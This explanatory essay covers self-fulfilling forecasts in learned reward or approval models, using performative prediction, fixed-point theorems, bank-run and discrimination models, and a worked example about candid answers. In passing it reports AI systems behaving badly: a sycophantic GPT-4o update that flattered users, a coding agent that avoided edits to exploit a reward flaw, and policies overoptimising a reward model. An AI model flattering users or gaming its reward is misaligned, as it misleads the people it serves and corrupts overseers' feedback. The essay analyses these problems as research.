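# Self-fulfilling forecasts in learned reward and approval models

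## How a forecast of approval can change the approval

An approval model, more often called a reward model, is a learned predictor of how people will rate what an AI system does. Developers use these models to train chatbots and coding assistants because a system tries out too many answers in training for people to rate them all. The people whose ratings the model predicts are called overseers, though another AI system can also fill this role. Acting on a prediction about overseers may change how they rate answers. If an approval model forecasts that overseers dislike some kind of answer, the system will mostly stop giving it. Overseers then get used to its absence, and their later ratings may confirm the forecast. Economists have worried about such forecasts since the 1920s, sociologists named them in the 1940s, and machine-learning researchers began studying them around 2020. The application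 to approval models is newer, and much of it is still inferred from theory.

### From ratings to behaviour

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, break into three steps. First, a language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a labeller marks the better one. Next, developers fit the reward model to those choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer, y₀, to the second, y₁:

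P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a labeller chooses either one is 0.5, and a lead of two points raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. So a reward model is a forecast of what a person will choose.

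The last step trains the policy, which is the part of the system that produces the answers. Training pushes it towards answers with a high value of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting far from the starting point, and β sets how heavy it is.

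A forecast of approval can also steer behaviour directly. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on a possible design for safe AI, an imagined agent called Arthur estimates the rating his overseer Hugh would give each available action if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

Two coding tools use an estimate of approval, explicit in one and implicit in the other, to decide which suggestions a programmer sees. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a filter in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The filter scored every suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the user's chance of accepting. For their own product, the code editor Cursor, they put a threshold into the reward itself. In their simplified account,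 the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the best policy is to show a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%.

### The loop, one link at a time

When the approval model forecasts that overseers will like a certain kind of answer, the policy gives more answers of that kind and fewer of others. This shapes what overseers expect, and they rate new answers against those expectations. Developers then fit the next approval model to the new ratings, and the process repeats.

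Evidence for these links is uneven, though it is fairly clear that feedback shapes behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably made the shift larger. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, so the episode can't show whether anyone's standards would have changed with longer use.

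Retraining, which closes the loop, can take only hours, so the people who use a system also continuously train it. Cursor's autocomplete team needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent.

The weakest step in this argument is the middle one, from what overseers see to what they come to expect. The closest experiment is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal dilemmas for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied afterwards with their real-world social interactions than people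 with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a machine leads people to expect more of friends and family. The effect is small and concerns ratings of interactions with humans. Each participant kept the same AI throughout, so the study did not test whether three weeks of flattery would make someone rate a candid AI lower afterwards. The running example below assumes that it would.

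Standard training methods leave out this link because they model a person's preferences as one fixed function, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their alternative, the rater's state of mind can change in response to what the system does, so the same act can earn different ratings at different times. In their toy case, a man named Bob values a push towards conspiracy theories at −100 before it has persuaded him and at +100 afterwards.

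Ratings can depend on the forecast even when nobody's taste changes, because the policy decides which answers raters see. Wolf and colleagues observe that this already makes repeated rounds of RLHF a case of a prediction altering its own data. But their labels came from a large, fixed reward model standing in for people, and a fixed model's judgments don't shift with exposure as a person's can. The problem in the running example is different because the rater changes and then gives the same candid answer a worse rating.

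### The response map

Let p be a forecast of approval, and let f(p) be the approval that follows once the system has acted on p. The function f, called the response map, combines the system's response to the forecast with the overseers' response to the system. If the forecast does not affect the system's behaviour, or the behaviour does not affect the ratings, then f is constant and forecasting approval is an ordinary statistical problem.

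A forecast p is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he told a parable about a sound bank that fails in 1932 because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. By contrast, he noted, predictions about Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that start out false. The condition f(p) = p is broader and also covers happy cases, such as a forecast of high approval that brings about high approval.

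Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework replaces the single number p with a predictive model, and f with a map from each model to the data that its use produces. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

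A forecast is self-negating if making it moves the feedback away from what it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then fill. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. An approval model could produce a self-negating forecast by predicting, correctly at first, that overseers enjoy a certain joke. The policy then puts the joke into every answer, and within a week the overseers dislike it.

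An equilibrium is a forecast together with the behaviour it causes, where the resulting feedback gives no reason to revise the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this condition to an echo chamber, because the data never challenge the model even though another model might have had a smaller error. Reaching equilibrium therefore shows only that further learning from the feedback would not change the forecast, and does not show that the forecast is good.

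Perdomo and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. People's habits take time to adjust, so f(p) is best read as the approval overseers give once they have lived with the behaviour long enough for their habits to settle.

### An illustration: candid answers

An assistant can respond to a user's flawed plan candidly, by pointing out the flaw, or soothingly. When the forecast approval rate for candid answers is high, the assistant is often candid, and overseers learn to expect candour and see its use. When the forecast rate is low, the assistant is candid only occasionally, so overseers grow unused to criticism, find it jarring and approve it less.

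For the shape of f, a curve from another setting will serve. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers then consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Their response map is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

They invented the curve to make a point and did not fit it to data from any bank. Applying it to candour goes a step further and is purely illustrative, since we have no data on overseers to support it. The curve does have the right general shape, because a higher forecast brings higher approval over nearly the whole range.

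A forecast fulfils itself exactly when the part after the first p is zero, which happens when one of the three brackets is zero. The table shows the calculation, with two other forecasts for comparison.

| Forecast p | Product of the three brackets | Approval that follows, f(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.036 | 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 × 0 × (−0.3) = 0 | 0.6 |
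| 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.014 | 0.8 + 0.021 = 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 |

So 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are the only self-fulfilling values, because a product of three such brackets can be zero at only three points. With the same assistant and the same overseers, the approval rate for candid answers could settle at either 90% or 10%, and the approval model would be right in both cases.

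The example reduces a lot to one number, whereas a real approval model scores each answer separately, and candour that suits one user may hurt another. The example also assumes that, even at p = 0.1, the assistant is candid often enough for overseers to rate its candour. If it stopped being candid altogether, the forecast could stay wrong for a different reason, because overseers would have no candid answers to rate.

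### Faults that look similar

The forecast of 10% is accurate, because prediction error is the gap between p and f(p), and at p = 0.1 there is no gap. Developers who suspected that the approval model had too little data, or poor data, could check it against new ratings and would find the 10% approval it predicted. Gathering more labels under the same behaviour would only make them more confident in the forecast.

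Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, explains why the people involved find this hard to see. They assume that their belief merely reflects how things are, which is reasonable because beliefs often do. His counterfactual test is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. For the assistant, that would mean acting for a while on a forecast of 0.9 and seeing whether overseers become more approving of candour. Testing the forecast's accuracy on past ratings cannot answer the question.

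A better-known failure is overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits flaws in a fixed reward model by finding answers that the model scores too highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the score keeps rising while the behaviour stops matching what people prefer. New ratings from overseers reveal the error because they differ from the forecast. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation tends to shrink as developers collect new labels and retrain, although a little of it remained after four rounds. Retraining does not help in this way when the forecast is self-fulfilling, because the old forecast helped to produce the new labels and they therefore match it.

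Flaws in how a system computes its reward belong with overoptimisation too. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward function did not penalise code that it never wrote. Cursor's engineers noticed that the share of responses with edits had fallen, and they changed the function. All of this could have happened without users changing their minds. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes a related distinction when it denies that performative prediction is just a new name for Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

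When someone tampers with the reward signal, the record no longer reflects the overseer's own ratings. The Arbital essay mentions one form of this, in which someone other than Hugh enters fraudulent approval data and Arthur's behaviour shifts in anticipation. The remedy is to control who can write to the record and check that each rating came from the person it names. In the candour example, these measures would leave approval at 10%, because the overseers gave every rating themselves, freely and sincerely.

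## When a self-fulfilling forecast exists

The candour curve has three self-fulfilling forecasts because Oesterheld and colleagues built them into the formula. A response map that nobody designed might have none. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern took roughly this view of economic forecasts in a 1928 book. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014, a history of American forecasting). Morgenstern compared forecasters to Sherlock Holmes chasing Professor Moriarty, each trying endlessly to outguess the other.

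Two papers gave the mathematical reply in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices, and a separate paper by Herbert Simon studied elections in which a published poll sways voters. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which influence nothing, from public ones, which can change the outcome. An approval model's forecast is public in this sense once the policy acts on it, even if no overseer sees the number.

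Suppose 60% of voters would choose a candidate if no poll appeared, but some voters side with the underdog, so each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her share by half a point. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because she will then get 55%. Publishing 56.7% instead lowers her share by about 3.3 points, to 56.7%, so that forecast comes true even though it changed the result.

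Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a self-fulfilling forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on their proofs in his 1961 work on rational expectations, the theory that people's economic forecasts are correct on average.

### The crossing argument

For a single approval rate, a self-fulfilling forecast exists if f is continuous and p and f(p) both lie between 0 and 1. To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which approval exceeds the forecast. At p = 0 this is f(0), which cannot be negative. At p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and at that p, f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's picture of the same argument, in which a line drawn from the left side of a square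 to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal.

On the candour curve, g(0) = 0.081 and g(1) = −0.054, so there must be a crossing between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving the interval finds one. Since g(0.5) is −0.024, a crossing lies between 0 and 0.5, and since g(0.25) is also negative, one lies between 0 and 0.25. Further halving closes in on 0.1 and misses the crossings at 0.6 and 0.9. The proof guarantees at least one self-fulfilling forecast, but it doesn't show how many there are or whether any of them is good.

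The halving method requires the value of f at each trial point. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects to the 1954 results on this ground, arguing that forecasters may never find the correct forecast because they would have to know the whole response map, including how far people will believe them. If the public only half believes a forecast, the map and its fixed point are different. Developers of an approval model could measure f(p) by acting on p until overseers' habits settled. Finding one fixed point to within 0.01 would take about seven such trials for a single kind of answer.

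### Many kinds of answer

A useful approval model forecasts approval rates for many kinds of answer at once, and approval of candour may depend on how often the assistant also jokes or flatters. With n kinds of answer, a forecast is a list of n approval rates, or a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The response map takes each point of the cube to a point in the same cube. Every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all used, and it covers this case. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

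If any one of these conditions fails, there may be no fixed point. Raw reward scores have no upper limit, so the set of possible forecasts is unbounded. If acting on a score of s always produced ratings that fit a score of s + 1, no score would be self-fulfilling. A closed set includes its own edges. If f(p) = (1 + p)/2 and the model can output any rate below 1 but not 1 itself, approval always exceeds the forecast, because the only fixed point is 1. Convexity excludes sets with holes, such as a ring, where a quarter turn moves every point. The cube of approval rates is bounded, closed and convex, so continuity is the only condition left to check.

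The theorem also assumes that the approval model can output any point in the cube. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a machine-learning model has a limited set of parameters and may be unable to express a perfect forecast. The natural substitute is a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a single stable model may not exist, and that finding one can be "PPAD-hard" even when it does. PPAD-hard problems have no known fast general method.

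Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit. In a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

### A map that jumps

Suppose the policy can use a joke that overseers enjoy until they hear it too often. If the forecast p is below one half, the policy uses the joke sparingly and overseers always approve, so f(p) = 1. If p is one half or more, the policy puts the joke in every answer and overseers never approve, so f(p) = 0. No forecast is self-fulfilling, because the graph of f jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Retraining on the latest ratings would make the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

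A forecaster can do better by randomising. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the forecast in each conversation is 0.49 or 0.51. Approval is 100% after the lower forecast and zero after the higher one, so approval and the forecasts both average 50%. The forecasts look perfectly accurate when rounded to one decimal place, but grouping the records by exact forecast shows that every one was badly wrong.

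The calculation assumes that overseers react to the forecast behind the answer they are judging. If they instead tire of the joke the more often they have heard it recently, a fair coin may produce the joke too often or too rarely. As long as approval falls gradually as the joke becomes more common, some other weighting of the coin brings approval to about 50%, by the same crossing argument.

Only a downward jump can take f from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. If a higher forecast never lowers approval, f has no downward jumps, and by Tarski's fixed-point theorem it has a fixed point however many upward jumps it makes. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", as in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. Overseers who like what they are used to resemble trackers, so candour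 should have a self-fulfilling forecast even if the policy switches abruptly, but the joke might not have one.

### Why real response maps may jump

Critics of the 1954 proofs doubted that social reactions are continuous, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel (1995) for the view that the proofs therefore rarely apply. Some apparent jumps don't rule out continuity. The share of ten overseers who approve can only change in tenths, but the probability that each approves can change smoothly, and f can represent that probability.

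Jumps in the policy are harder to dismiss. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the best policy depends on the reward. The value of each action changes smoothly with the reward. If no reward moves by more than d, no action's value moves by more than d/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. But the best action can jump, because when two answers tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either of them the only best answer. Splitting the choice evenly among tied answers does not remove the jump. If m answers tie and a tiny change favours one of them, a share (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to it at once, which is half for two answers and 90% for ten.

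Xu's theorems cover only the policy, so applying them to approval models requires a further inference. If a slight change in forecast approval switches the policy from soothing answers to candid ones, overseers suddenly see different answers, and their ratings may jump as well.

Training can soften the switch. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices, restores continuity at the cost of more random behaviour. The drift penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. If the starting policy gives candid and soothing answers equally often, and the candid answer leads by d points, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is candid with probability

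1 / (1 + exp(−d/β)).

With β = 0.1, moving d from −0.05 to 0.05 raises the share of candid answers from 38% to 62%. With β = 0.01, the same change raises it from 0.7% to 99.3%. The second curve is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point. But when overseers react against what they see, the curve may be so steep at that point that a tiny forecasting error moves approval most of the way from one extreme to the other.

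Fixed cut-offs cause jumps more directly. GitHub Copilot's 15% filter hid a suggestion scored at 14.9% and showed one at 15.1%. Farina and Perdomo describe a cut-off in Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below it may get extra help. Students just below the cut-off are much more likely to graduate than students just above it. A downward jump like this can leave no correct forecast.

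### Calibration whatever the response

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find randomised forecasts that are right on average in many respects at once, with no assumption about the shape of the response. His standard is performative multicalibration. Let x be a case, p the forecast for it and y the outcome that follows, on a scale from 0 to 1. A test c gives each pair of case and forecast a weight between −1 and 1. A predictor is multicalibrated to within ε if

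|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test in a chosen collection C, where E averages over the cases, the forecasts and the outcomes that those forecasts bring about. If the weight is 1 everywhere, the test checks only that average approval equals the average forecast. A weight of 1 on medical questions and 0 elsewhere checks the medical answers separately. Weights concentrated near p = 0.8 check that about 80% of the answers with such forecasts win approval.

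To meet this standard, Perdomo starts from a harder problem called online calibration. In every round, the forecaster commits to a rule that turns cases into forecasts. An opponent sees the rule, then chooses a case and its outcome, trying to make the forecasts look bad. Whatever the opponent does, existing algorithms ensure that the running total of c(x, p)(y − p) for every test grows only in proportion to √n over n rounds. Overseers who respond to forecasts cannot make them look worse than such an opponent can. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of outcomes, including the one that f produces, so f need not be continuous.

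One of these algorithms, K29, still uses the crossing argument, but on a different function. For each candidate forecast p, it adds up past errors (y minus the forecast), giving more weight to those whose case and forecast were similar to the current case and p. Call the total S(p). If S(1) is zero or positive, K29 forecasts 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, it forecasts 0. If neither holds, S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative, so it forecasts a point in between where S(p) = 0. The continuity condition now applies to the similarity measure, which the designer chooses. The next error can never have the same sign as S(p), so it cannot make a positive total larger or a negative total more negative.

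After n rounds the developer has n forecasting rules. The finished predictor picks one of them at random for each new case. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on every test in C is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where Regret(n) is the algorithm's limit on the running total and |C| is the number of tests. For K29 with a finite collection of tests, Regret(n) is √(n|C|), so the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many labels. For 100 tests and a million labels, it comes to about 0.02 with 95% confidence. No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, because even estimating the bias of an ordinary coin has the same limit.

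The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the tests. Suppose K29 is run on the joke example with only the test that weights all errors equally. It forecasts 1 and the overseers disapprove. The total error is now negative, so it forecasts 0 and they approve. It keeps alternating, and after any even number of rounds the average forecast and average approval are both 50%, although every forecast was as wrong as it could be. Adding the test c = p − 1/2 reveals the problem, since the average of (p − 1/2)(y − p) over these rounds is −1/2.

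For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proves that a predictor which passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable, meaning that no other predictor in the comparison class would have a smaller squared error on the data the first one produced. The alternating forecaster also fails this condition, because its squared error is 1 and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same data.

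Perdomo's theorem does not carry over directly to approval models because it assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not the mix of cases. An approval model's forecasts do change the mix, because they affect which answers the policy writes and therefore which answers overseers rate. Farina and Perdomo drop this assumption and let the data depend on the entire history of deployed models, as it would if overseers formed habits. They prove that a random mix of the models produced by any "no-regret" algorithm is approximately stable. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The usual no-regret guarantees require a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and a neural network's loss is not.

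Their guarantee also requires many deployments, and each would be slow if overseers' habits had to settle first. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for convex losses that needs exponentially fewer deployments, again without assuming continuity.

### Calibrated and useless

The same paper by Perdomo gives a result that should make us more cautious about calibration. He considers a yes-or-no outcome with no information to tell one case from another. If the forecast is p, the probability of a yes is p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is above 0.5. Every fixed forecast is therefore off by 0.01, so none is self-fulfilling.

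Now let a fair coin choose between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 + α, where α is tiny. The chances of a yes are 0.51 and 0.49 + α. Both the average forecast and the average outcome equal 0.5 + α/2. For any other test c, the average of c(p)(y − p) is

0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)),

which shrinks to zero with α as long as c is continuous in p. The predictor therefore passes every such test as closely as anyone likes. A discontinuous test could still tell the two forecasts apart, but here it would find an error of only about 0.01 in each.

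These forecasts carry no information about individual cases. The outcome is always 0 or 1 and the forecast is always about 0.5, so the squared error is about 0.25. This is close to the maximum for a fixed forecast, which is 0.2501, at forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. A constant forecast of 0 would reduce the squared error to 0.01 by making a yes very rare, and a constant forecast of 1 would do the same by making a yes almost certain. Neither of these two forecasts is exactly self-fulfilling.

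If the outcome were overseers' approval of some kind of answer, an audit could find the approval model well calibrated even though half the ratings were approvals and the model could not predict which. Replacing its forecast with 0 would turn nearly all overseers against that kind of answer. This would improve the accuracy score, because squared error is lower when approval is easier to predict.

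### Programs that predict themselves

An overseer may be an AI system that predicts what the policy will do, while the policy predicts what the overseer will do. If each predicts the other by running a copy of it, the copies run further copies and the computation never finishes. Self-prediction also leads to a paradox, because if a program predicts its own output and then does the opposite, any definite prediction it makes is false.

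*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves both problems with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. Each query consists of a program M and a probability p. The oracle must return 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

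A program might query the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, making the answer false. Always returning 0 would fail in the same way. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the one case where the oracle may randomise. Randomising makes a self-fulfilling forecast possible here, as it did in the example of the overseers who tired of the joke.

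Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a suitable oracle exists for all such programs at once, using an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Kakutani's theorem generalises Brouwer's to maps that may return a set of values at a point, provided each set is convex and the graph contains all its limit points. In the joke example, this adds a vertical line at p = 0.5 that joins approval of 1 to approval of 0, and the diagonal crosses this line halfway up. Each point on the vertical line stands for a random mixture of the two responses, so randomisation fills the gap left by the jump. The full proof works in infinitely many dimensions, one for every query and one for every program's output.

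The oracle also connects self-prediction to game theory. Fallenstein and colleagues give each agent a program that uses the oracle to choose whichever of two actions has the better expected consequences. When several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player chooses heads half the time. Morgenstern's endless chain of guesses between Holmes and Moriarty can stop in the same way, with each man randomising so that the other gains nothing by guessing further. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so players in a game with several equilibria can predict one another consistently in several ways.

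No ordinary program can compute a full reflective oracle, but a program can in principle approximate one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct "limit-computable" strategies. A program can approach such a strategy through a series of guesses that eventually settle, though it may never be able to detect that they have. Some of these strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know at the start which game they are playing.

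## Why there can be several, good and bad

A response map can have more than one self-fulfilling forecast only if approval rises steeply enough with the forecast. If a and b are both self-fulfilling, then f(b) − f(a) = b − a, so approval rises by exactly as much as the forecast from a to b. Somewhere between them, approval must therefore rise at least one for one with the forecast. If approval falls as the forecast rises, as with the overused joke, there can be at most one self-fulfilling forecast.

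### A slope of one

The slope of the candour curve at a forecast of 0.6 is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225, so near that point, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises approval by about 1.2 points. The same calculation gives a slope of 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9.

If f is continuous and crosses the diagonal between 0 and 1 with a slope above one, there is another crossing on each side. Approval exceeds the forecast just above 0.6 and falls short of it just below, so the crossing argument applies in both directions. A steep stretch that misses the diagonal doesn't guarantee more crossings. Suppose approval is 50% for forecasts up to 0.1, climbs steadily to 90% at a forecast of 0.3, and stays there. The slope on the climb is 2, but the only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.9.

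Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one self-fulfilling forecast if the slope everywhere stays below some fixed number less than one. The candour curve's steepest slope is about 1.245, which is not far above one. If every slope were a fifth smaller, there would be only one self-fulfilling forecast.

The slope is the product of two reactions, the policy's to the forecast and the overseers' to the policy. For a policy with a drift penalty β whose reward is the forecast approval rate, when candid and soothing answers tie and β = 0.1, each extra point of forecast approval for candour raises its share of answers by 2.5 points. The slope then reaches one if overseers add 0.4 points of approval for each extra point of candour. With β = 0.01, the policy's reaction is 25 points and the overseers need to add only 0.04. This suggests, by inference from the formula, that harder optimisation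 could create several equilibria even if overseers stayed the same. However, the steep stretch is short, and it creates extra equilibria only if the graph crosses the diagonal there.

### Strategic complementarity

Economists call it strategic complementarity when one person doing more of something makes it worthwhile for others to do more of it too. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) uses the idea to explain how an economy can get stuck in a slump that everyone would like to leave. In its basic model, many identical people each choose a level of effort. If one person's best effort is plotted against everyone else's, there is an equilibrium wherever the curve meets the diagonal, so the slope condition is the same as for approval.

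An example from the economist John Bryant has a slope of exactly one. Output per person depends on whoever works least, so nobody gains by working harder than the rest, and any level of effort up to some ceiling is an equilibrium if everyone shares it. The equivalent for an approval model would be overseers who approve of whatever they are used to. Then f(p) = p over a range, every forecast in that range fulfils itself, and we can't learn from the ratings what overseers would otherwise have wanted.

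Cooper and John also derive a multiplier. If something outside the loop raises approval by one point whatever the forecast, a stable equilibrium with slope s rises by about 1/(1 − s) points. For candour, that is 1.7 points at the low equilibrium and 2.8 at the high one.

In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) extended the theory to a wide class of games, including arms races and technology adoption, and proved that these games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium. If each player benefits when the others do more, everyone prefers the highest equilibrium. If some players benefit and others lose, the best equilibrium for one group is the worst for the other. People well served by an old technology may prefer the equilibrium in which few switch. Users of an assistant could split the same way, some wanting criticism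 and others reassurance.

### Runs on a sound bank

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that can fail even though its investments are perfectly safe. Each depositor puts in one dollar before knowing when she will need it. The bank invests the money in a project that returns more than a dollar per dollar invested if it runs to the end, but only the original dollar if the bank stops it halfway. At the halfway point, some depositors privately learn that they need their money now. The bank cannot check who they are, so it pays anyone who withdraws a fixed sum, somewhat more than a dollar, in order of arrival until the money runs out. Those who wait share whatever remains at the end.

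Suppose 100 depositors each put in $1, and half of them need their money early. The project doubles money left to the end, and the bank pays $1.20 for an early withdrawal. If only the 50 people in need withdraw, the bank pays out $60. The remaining $40 grows to $80, and the other 50 get $1.60 each, so they were right to wait. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank owes $120 but can raise only $100. It can pay 83 of them in full, and anyone who waits gets nothing, so even patient depositors do better to join the run. A patient depositor should run if she expects more than two thirds of depositors to withdraw.

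In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2023) explains that he and Diamond deliberately made the investments in their bank-run model riskless, because everybody already knew that risky ones could make a bank fail. He concedes that real bank runs don't look much like the model's simple equilibria, but he thinks its basic lessons still hold, including the value of deposit insurance, which removes depositors' reason to run.

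The bank model resembles approval only loosely. Depositors run because they fear that others will withdraw, whereas an overseer can rate a candid answer without guessing how anyone else would rate it. The bank's project is also equally good in both equilibria until the depositors interrupt it, so the model has no counterpart to an agent whose work gets better or worse in response to judgment.

### Employers who expect little

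*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models such an agent. Each worker belongs to one of two groups. The cost of acquiring a skill varies between workers but has the same distribution in both groups, and each worker decides whether to acquire the skill before meeting an employer. Every worker wants a demanding job that only skilled workers do well. The employer sees the worker's group and a test result, which is sometimes unclear.

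These numbers are invented, but the set-up follows one of their examples. A skilled worker passes the test 40% of the time, an unskilled worker fails it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Promoting an unskilled worker costs the employer three times what promoting a skilled one gains, so the employer promotes a worker with an unclear result only if that worker is at least 75% likely to be skilled. Promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1.

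| Share employers expect to be skilled | Chance of skill after an unclear test | Employer's response to an unclear test | Rise in chance of promotion from having the skill | Share who acquire the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | Promotes | 100% − 20% = 80 points | 80% |
| 40% | 67% | Does not promote | 40% − 0% = 40 points | 40% |

Both expectations come true, and employers can hold a different one about each group indefinitely. The response map is flat at 40% for expectations below one half and at 80% above, and the jump between them allows two self-fulfilling expectations, as a steep slope would. If a correct promotion is worth 1 to the employer, the average profit per worker is 0.68 in the first row and 0.16 in the second. Coate and Loury prove that the higher expectation is better for both employers and workers. They add that anyone who blames the gap on the less skilled group's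 inherent limitations is mistaken, even though employers are right about how many of its members have the skill.

Discrimination of this kind is also hard to end permanently in experiments. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, induced it in a simple laboratory labour market and then paid firms a subsidy for hiring the workers they had been passing over. The subsidy nearly eliminated discriminatory hiring, but few of the benefits lasted after it ended.

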